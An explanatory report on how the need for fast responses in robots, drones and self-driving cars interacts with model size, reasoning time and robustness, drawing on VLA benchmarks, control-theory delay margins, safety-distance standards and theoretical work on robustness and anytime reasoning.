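# How the need for fast responses affects the robustness of AI in robots and vehicles

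## Why robots and vehicles must act on time, and what is given up for speed

Robots, drones and self-driving vehicles operate in a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The world keeps changing during each cycle. For example, a pedestrian may step off the kerb or a cup may start to slip. Latency is the time from a sensor reading to the action based on it, and the deadline is the latest moment at which that action is still useful or safe. Many of these machines now run large neural networks, some with billions of parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training). The time needed to run the network, called inference latency, is part of the total latency and ranges from a few milliseconds to half a minute.

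Builders who need a quicker machine can pick a smaller network or give the model less time to reason. The quicker machine may then cope less well with situations its training did not cover, but the evidence is mixed. Delay does harm, but smaller models are not always faster, and some ways of speeding up a model barely reduce its performance.

### A bowl and a moving plate

*VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies delay with a simulated task in which a robot arm has to set a bowl down on a narrow plate sliding at 0.1 metres per second. The bowl has to land in a zone of about 3 cm around the plate's centre.

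In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) timed a physical robot's response, from camera frame to joint movement, by pointing its camera at a screen that displayed a running clock. The camera stamped the frame 17.7 ms after the actual capture, and the frame took another 32.8 ms to reach the computer. The model then needed 61.6 ms to produce movements, and the joints followed the command 15.3 ms later. These delays total about 127 ms, roughly half of which comes from outside the AI model, and the plate travels 1.3 cm in that time.

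Many robots also send their images over a network to a more powerful computer. *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, lists the delays for one such mobile robot: 97 ms for the model, 21 ms for the network, 11 ms for resizing images and about 10 ms for everything else, or 139 ms in all. These figures leave out the camera and the motors. Adding the delays that Wu and colleagues measured for those on a different robot gives a rough total of 200 ms. In that time the plate moves 2 cm, two-thirds of the permitted error, and the arm is lowering the bowl towards a spot that the plate has partly left. A car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 m in the same time, which is why formulas for safe distance include a reaction time.

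The model's share of the delay varies a lot. The robot in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a total latency of about 40 ms, of which about 30 ms was spent getting sensor data to the computer and only 5 ms running a small neural network. An even smaller network would barely reduce the total latency.

### How the model turns images into movement

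A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. In most current VLAs, a vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction, and a smaller "action expert" produces the movements. In π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence, the image encoder has 400 million parameters, the language model 2 billion and the action expert 300 million. The action expert starts from random numbers and runs a fixed number of times, ten by default, to refine them into a usable movement. Some other VLAs generate actions one token at a time, the way a chatbot generates text, which usually takes longer.

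Each time a VLA runs, it produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. Physical Intelligence's models produce 50 actions per chunk, enough for one second. Chunks keep the motion smooth and let the model run less often, but the image a chunk is based on gets older as the robot carries out the actions. This age is called observation staleness.

Under synchronous execution, the robot finishes its actions, stops, waits for the model and starts again. If it executes $H$ actions per chunk and the model's delay lasts as long as $L$ actions, the average staleness is $(H-1)/2 + L$ action steps. Wen and colleagues ran their robot at 20 actions per second with $H = 5$. At that rate, a 200 ms delay lasts four steps, so the average staleness is six steps, or 300 ms. The plate moves 3 cm in those 300 ms, so the 200 ms delay alone understates the problem.

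Waiting also slows the robot down. In *vla.cpp* (2026), an industrial arm moved a cup in chunks of 25 actions at a nominal 20 actions per second. Its effective rate is approximately

$$f = \frac{S}{L_{\mathrm{rt}} + S\,\Delta t}$$

where $S$ is the number of actions per chunk, $L_{\mathrm{rt}}$ the round trip to the model in seconds and $\Delta t$ the time per action. As the round trip grew from 111 ms to 3.65 s, the measured rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions per second. Physical Intelligence adds that its models never saw such pauses in their training data.

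Under asynchronous execution, the robot avoids pauses by continuing to move on earlier output while the model computes. If the model also starts a new run as soon as the last one ends, average staleness becomes $(3L-1)/2$ steps. With a 50 ms delay ($L = 1$), that is one step, compared with two for a synchronous robot with $H = 5$ and an infinitely fast model. Changing the schedule can therefore sometimes reduce staleness more than any change of model. However, a new chunk may not match the motion already under way, which makes the arm jerk. Physical Intelligence's remedy, real-time chunking, holds fixed the actions that the robot will have carried out before the new chunk is ready and has the model fill in the rest to match, much as image software fills in a missing patch of a photograph.

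Unexpected events add another delay, because somebody may nudge the plate just after the camera has taken its picture, and the robot won't see the change until the next one. *FlashVLA* (2026) uses a simple model, in which the average reaction time is the inference time plus half the interval between updates. In this model, a VLA that takes 100 ms for inference and delivers new actions every 500 ms reacts after 350 ms on average.

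### Typical speeds

Human reflexes set a demanding standard for robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from the Grid Robotics group, cites physiological measurements in which a person's grip begins to tighten about 74 ms after an object starts to slip, and reflexes begin to correct a stumble after 60 to 140 ms. No large model can reason that fast, so robot builders layer several control loops that run at different speeds. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a network of only 10 million parameters that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second, a second network that turns camera images and touch into joint targets 200 times a second, and a slower one that interprets scenes and language. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives general ranges of 50 to 1,000 updates a second for body control and about 5 to 200 for learned skills.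 A frontier language model in charge of the task takes several seconds to tens of seconds per decision.

VLAs sit in the middle, and their response times vary widely. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open models on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to run onboard (on the machine itself, with no network in between). With all optional speed-ups off, a single call took between 77 ms and 6.3 s. The two models that write out their reasoning before they act took 2.4 s and 4.5 s.

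The gap is larger still for general-purpose models. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controlling simulated robots directly, with π0.5, a later Physical Intelligence VLA, on 74 matched tasks. The median time from an observation to the next action was 31.9 s for Astra and 0.11 s for π0.5. Neither model had any training specific to these tasks, and in the success comparison Astra completed every task that π0.5 completed and some that it did not. However, the plate would have travelled more than three metres during Astra's 31.9 s delay.

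How quickly a robot must respond depends on its task. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calls 10 model runs a second acceptable and 100 high-performance, but it derives both figures from the frame rates of ordinary cameras, not from any test of whether robots succeed at those speeds.

### Ways to cut latency

| Method | How it saves time | What happens to the model's abilities |
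|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Less arithmetic and less data to read from memory | They change: it is a different model |
| Distillation | Builders train a small model to imitate a larger one | They change: the small model may miss what the imitation did not cover |
| Quantization | The computer stores the model's numbers with fewer bits | They can change, often very little |
| Pruning | Builders remove parts of the model, or of its input | They can change, depending on what goes |
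| Fewer generation steps | The action expert refines each movement fewer times | They can change, and the method often needs retraining |
| Shorter reasoning budget | The model does less step-by-step reasoning before it answers or acts | The model stays the same, but its decisions can differ |
| Faster hardware or software | The same calculation finishes sooner | They stay the same, apart from rounding |
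| Overlapping computation with movement | The robot no longer waits | They stay the same, but the robot moves on while the model works from an older image |

Using a smaller model does not always reduce latency. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) includes some smaller VLAs with higher latency than larger ones. Pruning can leave the model itself unchanged. *ActPrune* (2026) discards some of the pieces into which a VLA divides its camera images, and requires no retraining.

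Cutting generation steps saves a lot of time with little loss in performance. Wu and colleagues retrained π0.5 to generate its movements in two steps instead of ten, which cut inference time from 61.6 to 22.0 ms. Inference became less than five times faster because the model still has to interpret the images once per run. The robot did slightly worse at folding clothes.

Reasoning also adds delay, because a language model produces one token at a time and normally has to finish its whole chain of reasoning before it outputs an action. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) proposes training the model to state its action first and explain it afterwards, so that the explanation can be cut off when the robot must act quickly. Xu and colleagues found that skipping the reasoning of one VLA, DeepThinkVLA, reduced the time per call from 2,396 to 142 ms. They caution that timing doesn't measure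 task success, which has to be tested separately when reasoning is skipped.

Better software and storing weights in fewer bits can make a model much faster without reducing its number of parameters. On the Jetson, Xu and colleagues cut a π0.5 call from 318 to 128 ms by compiling the program, to 73 ms with a specialised runtime, and to 44 ms by storing many of the weights in 4 bits. In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025), a VLA with billions of parameters caught a falling pen in ten out of ten attempts, about as quickly as a person could. The researchers call the learning involved trivial, so the result is evidence of speed but provides little evidence about robustness.

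The distinction between altering a model and merely running it faster is not always clear. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 8-bit storage left the actions of π0.5 nearly identical (a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction), while 4-bit storage lowered the similarity to 0.934 in the worst case. Compilation, which is supposed to leave the model unchanged, sometimes flipped a command to the gripper. These results don't show that the robot fails more often, since a robot that looks again a moment later can correct a small error, but they do mean that even a speedup described as "only a software change" should be tested for its effect on the robot's actions.

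Stronger hardware is mostly located off the robot. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical 81-billion-parameter version of π0 could run 9.6 times a second on a datacentre chip, while a 17-billion-parameter version would run only 2.1 times a second on the Jetson. However, a slow mobile connection to a distant datacentre raises the latency of even the original small π0 to 273 ms. A drone or car without a reliable network connection must use its onboard computer, so the pressure to shrink the model is strongest there.

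### Three meanings of robustness

Robustness is how well a system keeps working and stays safe when conditions differ from those it was trained or tested on. Researchers use the word for at least three abilities.

Most robot studies use "robustness" to mean success under distribution shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions in use, such as new lighting or a moved camera. Wen and colleagues encountered such a shift by accident. Three VLAs that each succeeded about 97% of the time in the standard layouts succeeded 93.5%, 74% and 56% of the time on the bowl task when the plate started in a different place, even with it almost still and no added delay.

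Security researchers usually use "robustness" to mean resistance to deliberately misleading input, such as a sticker that makes a vision system misread a road sign. An attacker searches for the model's weak points, so good results under ordinary variation are weak evidence that the model will withstand an attack.

The third ability is recognizing hazards, such as hot liquid close to a child's hand or a knife that the robot is about to pass to someone blade first. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* treats this as part of safety and ties it to prediction, such as foreseeing that pulling one box from a stack may topple the others. A small controller could work well in any light and still be unable to recognize a knife. A study that finds compression harmless under changed lighting therefore does not show that compression leaves hazard recognition intact.

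### The claim in four links

The argument that the need for speed makes these machines less robust runs through four links, each of which evidence can test:

1. Delay harms performance.
2. Deployers respond with smaller models or less reasoning.
3. Those choices reduce robustness.
4. The loss of robustness affects safety, through collisions, injuries or damage.

In the conveyor-belt trials in *RealtimeWAM* (2026), the robot succeeded substantially less often once inference took more than about 90 ms, although the belt moved at only one metre per minute. The belt advances 1.5 mm in 90 ms, so its movement during a single model call probably cannot explain the drop by itself. The robot also paused for every call.

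Benchmarks cannot show how deployers respond to the need for speed. Physical Intelligence wrote that pauses between chunks "discourage us from scaling up the size of our models", a direct statement of the temptation to keep models small. But it wrote this while introducing real-time chunking, a method that deals with the delay without changing the model's size.

Testing the effect on robustness requires comparing the same model in unfamiliar conditions before and after the change, because two separately trained models of different sizes differ in too many other ways. The effect on safety is also uncertain, because less reasoning might even make a machine safer. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight models steer an agent through simulated streets where events continued while the models reasoned. More reasoning slightly reduced collisions while the agent was carrying out its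 actions, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but increased collisions while it stood waiting for a decision from 34.3 to 56.1.

Adaptive compute, which means spending more computation on some decisions than on others, might avoid the trade-off between speed and robustness. It needs a gate, a component that selects which situations get slower, more careful treatment. It also needs a fallback, a simple action known to be safe, such as stopping or hovering, that the robot can take while the slower process runs. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends a similar design, in which a fast monitor can stop the robot without using the large model. Adaptive compute still depends on the gate detecting difficult situations in time and on a safe fallback being available. A robot arm can usually hold still safely, but stopping is dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

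## What theory says about delay, model size and time to think

Engineers have used well-tested formulas for decades to estimate how delay harms performance. Theoretical results on whether smaller models or shorter reasoning reduce robustness are newer, and they rest on assumptions that a robot in a kitchen or a car on a street may not meet.

### Delay and stability

A late correction can be worse than none. Someone adjusting a shower that takes a few seconds to change temperature often turns the tap too far, and then too far back, because the water they feel reflects an earlier setting of the tap. A robot arm can overshoot in the same way. If it swings past its target and the command to return arrives late, the arm may already be on its way back, and the command then pushes it past the target on the other side. With enough delay, each swing is larger than the last.

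Control engineers measure how close a loop is to this point by treating an error as a regular oscillation. A loop corrects slow oscillations strongly and very fast ones hardly at all. At one frequency in between, the crossover frequency, the correction is exactly as large as the error. A loop with a higher crossover frequency reacts faster. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the correction could have at this frequency before it reinforced the error instead of cancelling it. (A full oscillation is 360 degrees, or 2π radians.)

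A delay of $\tau$ seconds makes an oscillation of $\omega$ radians per second lag by $\omega\tau$ radians. The delay margin, the longest extra delay that a loop can bear before it becomes unstable, is therefore

$$\text{delay margin} = \frac{\text{phase margin (radians)}}{\text{crossover frequency (radians per second)}}$$

Laurent Lessard derives this formula in *Delay and delay margin*, from his online notes on control. A loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second tolerates about 79 ms of extra delay. A loop with the same phase margin that reacts twice as fast, at 20 radians per second, tolerates only 39 ms. A slow loop in Lessard's *stability margins* also has a phase margin of 45 degrees, but its crossover frequency is about 0.8 radians per second, so it tolerates almost a full second. The 127 ms delay that Wu and colleagues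 measured between camera and joints would destabilise the two faster loops, unless their designers had allowed for it, but not the slow one.

Raising the gain, which is how strongly the controller responds to an error, makes a loop faster but less tolerant of delay. In one of Lessard's exercises, a tenfold increase in gain cuts the delay margin from 3.49 s to 0.296 s. In another example, a simple machine that would be stable at any gain becomes unstable above a gain of about 8.4 once its loop contains a 0.2 s delay. At gain $K$, this type of controller reduces the effect of a steady push to $1/(1+K)$ of its original size, so under that gain limit at least a tenth of the effect always remains. Builders who accept a longer delay therefore often have to make the robot respond more gently, which leaves it less able to resist bumps and unexpected loads even when the loop remains stable.

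Prediction can recover part of the loss. The Smith predictor, which dates from 1957, is a controller that uses a built-in model of the machine to work out the effects of commands before the sensors can measure them. This works as long as the model is accurate, but an arm that picks up a heavier box than expected no longer moves as predicted. The controller also cannot predict a push from a passer-by. Prediction therefore helps least in the unfamiliar conditions where robustness matters.

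The delay margin is exact only for linear systems whose behaviour does not change over time. A VLA may respond strongly to a small change in one scene and not at all to a similar change in another, so it is not such a system and has no single crossover frequency. Engineers can calculate a margin for the joint controllers underneath a VLA, but the formula is only a guide for the VLA itself.

### Delay and distance

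A stable machine can still hit something if it reacts too late, so safety engineers require enough distance to allow for its response time.

For cars, one such rule comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They assume a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The car behind goes on accelerating throughout its response time $\rho$ and only then brakes, at a gentler rate. The minimum following distance is

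$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration, $b_{\min}$ is the least braking it will apply and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking by the front car. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

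Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, with an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s, the formula gives 22.8 m. An extra 100 ms raises this to 25.1 m. Of that increase, 1.4 m is the distance covered at the original speed, and the rest comes from the assumption that the car accelerates during the response time and so brakes from a higher speed. At 100 km/h, the same 100 ms adds 4.3 m.

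A machine that moves more slowly has more time to compute. If the gap stays at 22.8 m, both cars can make up for the extra 100 ms by slowing from 50 to 47 km/h. To make up for a full extra second, they would have to slow to 26 km/h. Slowing down that much might be acceptable for a delivery robot on a pavement, but not for a car on a motorway.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following their rule will not hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. They want regulators to set the parameters, because very cautious values would stop traffic from flowing. The proof also assumes that the rear car has noticed the front car. A smaller vision model might shorten the response time $\rho$ and so reduce the required distance, but the distance formula does not account for any cars the smaller model misses. The paper treats sensing errors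 separately.

Factories use a simpler formula to decide how far a light curtain or laser scanner must be from a dangerous machine. In earlier editions of the standard ISO 13855 it was

$$S = K\,T + C$$

where $S$ is the separation distance, $K$ the speed of an approaching person, $T$ the response time and $C$ an allowance for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before triggering it. The 2024 edition replaces $C$ with two terms, one for reach and one for factors such as measurement uncertainty. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, $K$ is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a moving arm. An extra 100 ms therefore adds 16 cm for a walking person and 20 cm for a reaching hand. If the machine itself moves towards the person, its own travel during the response time comes on top.

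ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines $T$ as the time from the triggering of the sensor until the risk is down to the intended level, including the time the machine needs to stop. Pilz explains that engineers who measure $T$ must use the highest of ten measurements. If a machine relied on a model to stop, and the model usually answered in 100 ms but sometimes reasoned for two seconds, $T$ would have to include the full two seconds. A robot that waited for GPT-6 Astra, with the median delay of 31.9 s mentioned above, would need about 51 m of clear floor around it. The standard's values of $K$ leave out running and falling, and the standard applies only to people aged 14 and over, so it is a poor guide to how far a household robot should keep from a toddler.

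Drones often cannot solve the problem by braking, because they have to keep up their speed. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, studied a robot that flies through static obstacles at constant forward speed and can only dodge sideways. A simplified version of their calculation gives the maximum speed as

$$v_{\max} = \frac{s}{\tau + \sqrt{2r/a}}$$

where $s$ is the distance at which the drone detects an obstacle, $\tau$ its perception latency, $r$ how far it has to move sideways and $a$ its sideways acceleration. Take a drone that detects a pole at 5 m and must move half a metre at 10 m/s². With a latency of 50 ms it can fly at 13.7 m/s, and with 150 ms at 10.7 m/s. A more sluggish drone with a fifth of the acceleration loses much less, going from 6.6 to 5.8 m/s, because most of its time goes on the dodge itself.

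Detection range can matter more than latency. If a larger vision model recognised the pole at 10 m instead of 5 m, it could have a latency of 416 ms instead of 50 ms and the agile drone could still fly at 13.7 m/s. Streaming perception tests this kind of trade-off experimentally by scoring a detector against the scene as it is when the output arrives.

Later work has made the calculation more realistic. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) adds the time for that rotation. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) covers moving obstacles and includes the time the software takes to decide whether to dodge. Both additions leave less time for the vision model.

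### Model size and robustness

The best-known theoretical reason to expect small models to be fragile is the "universal law of robustness", which Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). The law concerns a model's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in output per unit of change in input. If the constant is high, a tiny change to some images can produce a large change in the model's answer.

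Suppose a model with $p$ parameters learns from $n$ noisy examples, each described by $d$ numbers, and fits them so closely that it reproduces part of the noise. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits, Bubeck and Sellke show that its Lipschitz constant $L$ must be at least of the order

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Cutting the number of parameters to a quarter doubles this minimum. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

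The proof works by counting. In many dimensions, a smooth function has almost the same value for nearly all inputs, so one chosen without seeing the data has a chance of at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$ of matching $n$ partly random answers. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $\exp(p)$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match the answers only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which can be rearranged to give the law.

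Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation, which trains the small network to imitate a large one, improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size. The counting argument also applies to quantized networks, because a network with $p$ parameters of 4 bits each can represent at most $2^{4p}$ functions.

A high Lipschitz constant could also make a robot less tolerant of delay. When a small change in the image produces a large change in the command, the model acts as a high-gain controller, and high gain reduces the delay margin. A small model might therefore lose part of the benefit of its speed, but only if it is oversensitive in situations that the robot meets.

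The law has three main assumptions. The model's output must change smoothly as its parameters change, and the parameters must not be enormous. The inputs must satisfy "isoperimetry", the condition behind the claim that smooth functions are nearly constant in many dimensions. The training answers must contain noise, and the model must fit them with an error below the noise level. As Bubeck and Sellke point out, the law does not apply if builders stop training before the model begins to learn the noise.

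Other researchers have relaxed some of the conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers arbitrary distributions of inputs, but its minimum for neural networks falls to the order of $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$ that made the original law demanding. The original also assumes that examples are independent, but successive frames of a robot's video depend on each other. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) includes a version for data in which each example depends on the one before, and another for models with several outputs, such as the positions of several joints.

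Applying the law to real data involves a lot of guesswork. Bubeck and Sellke tried it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but the digits vary in far fewer ways, so they guessed an effective dimension between 15 and 150. From this they estimated that a robust network would need one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by another group, networks trained to resist misleading input began to succeed at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of the time had. Bubeck and Sellke call the whole comparison "highly speculative".

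Applying the law to a robot takes more guesswork, because nobody knows which training data to count. Suppose a VLA learns from a million frames of robot video with an effective dimension of 50, so that $nd$ is 50 million. A model with 3 billion parameters and a replacement with 500 million are both far above that, so the law gives no reason to avoid the smaller one. But VLAs start from models already trained on huge collections of images. Counting a billion of those images makes $nd$ 50 billion. Both models then have fewer parameters than $nd$, and the minimum Lipschitz constant is about 4 for the larger and 10 for the smaller. It is also unknown whether these models fit their data closely enough for the law to apply at all.

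Even with the right numbers, the law would not predict how a small model copes with distribution shift. It gives a minimum for sensitivity at the worst point, and a large model can be just as sensitive as a small one if its training did nothing to make it smooth. The law also concerns small changes in input, like those an attacker might make to a road sign, whereas moving a camera changes almost every pixel. A smooth model may respond to a moved camera with the wrong movement, while a less smooth one that has seen many camera positions may do well. The law is therefore better evidence about deliberately misleading input than about new lighting or a moved camera, and it does not directly address whether a model recognises a hazard.

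### Time to think

Builders can also speed up responses by letting the same model reason for less time. Computer scientists worked out the basic theory of this choice in the late 1980s and 1990s. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can stop at any moment and return an answer, and whose answers improve the longer it runs. Eric Horvitz studied how a system should weigh better answers against the harm from delay, including in emergency medicine. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the eventual decision minus the harm from the time it takes. A machine should keep computing only while that value is positive.

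Suppose the quality of a decision after $t$ seconds of thought is $1-\exp(-t/\tau)$. Quality then rises quickly at first and levels off near 1, and $\tau$ determines how fast. Suppose also that each second of delay costs $c$ in the same units. The net benefit is

$$U(t) = 1 - e^{-t/\tau} - ct$$

The best moment to stop comes when the next instant of thought gains exactly as much as it costs, that is, when $\frac{1}{\tau}e^{-t/\tau} = c$. Solving for $t$ gives

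$$t^* = \tau \ln\frac{1}{c\tau}$$

as long as $c\tau$ is less than 1. If it is 1 or more, the machine should act at once.

With $\tau = 0.2$ s and $c = 1$ per second, the best thinking time is about 0.32 s and the net benefit is 0.48. Stopping after 0.1 s would give 0.29. Thinking for a full second would produce an almost perfect decision, but the penalty for delay would cancel the whole benefit. If that penalty is five times as large ($c = 5$), the best thinking time is zero. It is also zero at $c = 1$ for a slow reasoner with $\tau = 2$ s, however good its final answer would be.

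A robot can change $c$, the penalty for delay, by changing what it does. If $c$ is proportional to speed, a robot with $c = 5$ can reduce it to 1 by slowing to a fifth of its speed, and then has a reason to think for 0.32 s. But stopping does not always reduce $c$ to zero. The simulated agents that Xu, Ren and colleagues tested had most of their collisions while standing still, waiting for a decision.

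Shlomo Zilberstein extended the theory to systems with several parts and distinguished two kinds of algorithm. Interruptible algorithms can stop without notice, while "contract" algorithms need a time limit set in advance and may have no useful result if stopped early. Many current robot models are closer to the contract type. An action expert usually has only a half-finished movement after five of its ten steps, and a model that reasons first has no action until it finishes. Russell and Zilberstein showed that a contract algorithm can serve as an interruptible one if the machine runs it repeatedly, doubling the time limit each time, and keeps the last finished answer. In the worst case, this takes four times as long to reach a given quality. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* proposes training a model to state its action before its explanation, which also makes an answer available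 early.

The formula for $t^*$ assumes that delay does harm at a steady rate, but many robots face something closer to a hard deadline. If a cup will hit the floor in 400 ms, thinking longer does almost no harm until the last moment at which a grab could succeed, and after that even the best answer is useless. The robot should then use most of the available time and leave a margin for variation in how long the model and the motors take.

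It also assumes a known relationship between computing time and the quality of the machine's decisions. Engineers can measure this relationship in familiar situations. In an unfamiliar one, the first answer may be badly wrong and more computation may help unusually much, or the model may not have learned what it needs, in which case more computation won't help. Estimating which is the case also takes time. The gates in adaptive-compute systems are attempts to make this estimate with little computation.

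### Large models in real time

So far, a slow model has meant a robot that acts late and seldom. With enough hardware, these two effects can be separated. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, analysed agents that learn by trial and error in an environment that does not pause for them. They measure regret, the reward an agent loses compared with an ideal one that acts at every step without delay, and split it into three parts:

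$$\text{regret} = \text{learning} + \text{inaction} + \text{delay}$$

Learning regret comes from having to explore. Inaction regret builds up whenever the agent has no action ready and the machine uses a default action, such as staying still. Delay regret arises because each action responds to a situation that has since changed.

An agent that finishes one computation before starting the next can accumulate inaction regret indefinitely, and a larger model makes this worse. Running many copies of the model with staggered starting times can eliminate this regret. If inference takes ten seconds and the environment advances 60 steps a second, about 600 copies can together deliver an action at every step. However, each action is still based on an observation that is ten seconds old.

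The effect of delay depends on how predictable the environment is. In the worst case that Riemer and colleagues consider, an agent that acts $k$ steps late loses at least a share $1-q^k$ of the possible reward. Here $q$ is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. With $q = 0.99$ and 60 steps a second, the minimum loss is about 6% for a 100 ms delay and about 45% for a one-second delay. In a fully predictable environment, $q$ is 1 and delay causes no loss.

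Their experiments with video games are consistent with this. In Tetris, where pieces keep falling, agents that waited for each computation did no better than random play once the model had a million parameters or more, while staggered agents still scored well at much larger sizes. In Krull, a fairly predictable Atari game, staggered agents beat human scores despite a long delay. In Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, even a delay of three steps (50 ms) made human-level play very difficult. The researchers used small networks for all the Tetris agents and gave them the delays of larger ones. This isolates the effect of delay, but it cannot show that a larger model would have played better.

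The hardware is an obstacle for robots. Riemer and colleagues gave each copy of the model its own processor core, and the number of copies needed grows in proportion to inference time. A drone cannot carry 600 copies of a large model. Action chunks also avoid inaction and need less hardware, but they make the robot act on older observations. Riemer and colleagues also caution against assuming that larger models are safer. They write that earlier studies of reinforcement learning often found that limiting a model's capacity improved generalisation, so larger models may be a poor choice where data is scarce and safety is critical.

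Many machines combine a fast controller with a slow one. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2021), Nakahira and colleagues explain why this can work better than any single controller. Their example is a mountain biker, who has to absorb bumps that come without warning while following a trail visible well ahead. In their experiment, people steered along a winding trail in a driving game while bumps disturbed the wheel. The researchers varied the steering's delay and accuracy.

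In a simple version of their theory, the largest error, measured in multiples of the largest disturbance per time step, is

$$T + \frac{1}{2^R - 1}$$

where $T$ is the delay in steps and $R$ is the number of bits of information that the controller can use per step. The first term is the error that builds up before any correction arrives, and the second comes from imprecise corrections. Nerves that carry signals faster tend to carry less information, so improving one term worsens the other. Suppose each step of delay buys a tenth of a bit. A delay of one step then gives an error of 14.9, four steps give 7.1 and ten steps give 11. The best compromise is neither the fastest controller nor the most precise.

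If the rider can see the trail 30 steps ahead, a planner can take all 30 steps without being late, which gives it three bits and reduces its error to 1/7. The same planner would handle bumps very badly, because 30 steps of disturbance would build up before it reacted. A quick, crude reflex for the bumps and a slow, precise planner for the trail can therefore outperform one controller that has to compromise between the two. This argument depends on surprises needing only simple reactions and on anything complicated being visible in advance. The Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one when necessary, also relies on simple reactions being good enough in an emergency.

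### What theory cannot settle

Some dangers are both sudden and hard to understand. If a child reaches for a pan of hot oil just as the robot lifts it, a reflex that holds the arm still may leave the oil above the child's hand. To respond well, the robot needs the slow model's knowledge at the fast model's speed. Theory explains why such cases are difficult, but not how often they occur or how much of the slow model's knowledge a small, fast model could learn.

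The formulas also need inputs that can only come from measurement. For the agile drone above, cutting latency from 150 to 50 ms is worthwhile only if it shortens the detection range by less than about a fifth. A smaller vision model might lose 5% of its range in clear air and half of it in fog, and the theory cannot predict which models will do so. Latency is also an input to all the formulas, so they cannot be used to determine whether a smaller model would be faster.

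## Experiments that change only the delay

Researchers can test the effect of delay by delaying the output of an unchanged model and counting how often the model fails. Any drop in performance then comes from the delay, because nothing else has changed. These experiments can show that delay does harm, but they cannot show that a smaller model would do better, because they don't test one.

### Scoring a detector against the present

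Ordinary tests of object detectors, the models that find cars and pedestrians in camera images, ignore delay. They compare a detector's output with the image it came from, so a detector that takes most of a second can score as well as an instant one. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) uses a stricter test on video of traffic in two US cities. For each frame, at 30 frames per second, the test compares the detector's most recent finished output, however old, with where the objects are in that frame.

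The most accurate detector tested needed about 700 ms per frame. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and outlining objects correctly, was 38.0 in the ordinary test and 6.2 in the streaming test.

Builders often respond by choosing a detector that keeps up with the camera. A fast detector that shrank each image to a fifth of its width and height took 31 ms, less than the 33 ms between frames, but scored only 6.0. It missed almost all small objects, and distant cars and pedestrians look small. The best detector used in the ordinary way scored 12.0. It worked on half-size images and took 57 ms, too slow to process every frame, but it was much better at finding objects than the fast detector.

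This best compromise shifted when Li and colleagues added ways of coping with delay. The score rose to 13.0 when the detector waited for the next frame instead of starting on one that was about to go out of date. Extrapolating each object's motion to the present raised it to 16.7. With extrapolation, it became worthwhile to spend more time on each image, and the best setting now used three-quarter-size images, took 93 ms and scored 17.8.

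Unlimited processors, which the researchers simulated, raised the score only to 20.3, because each frame still takes as long to finish.

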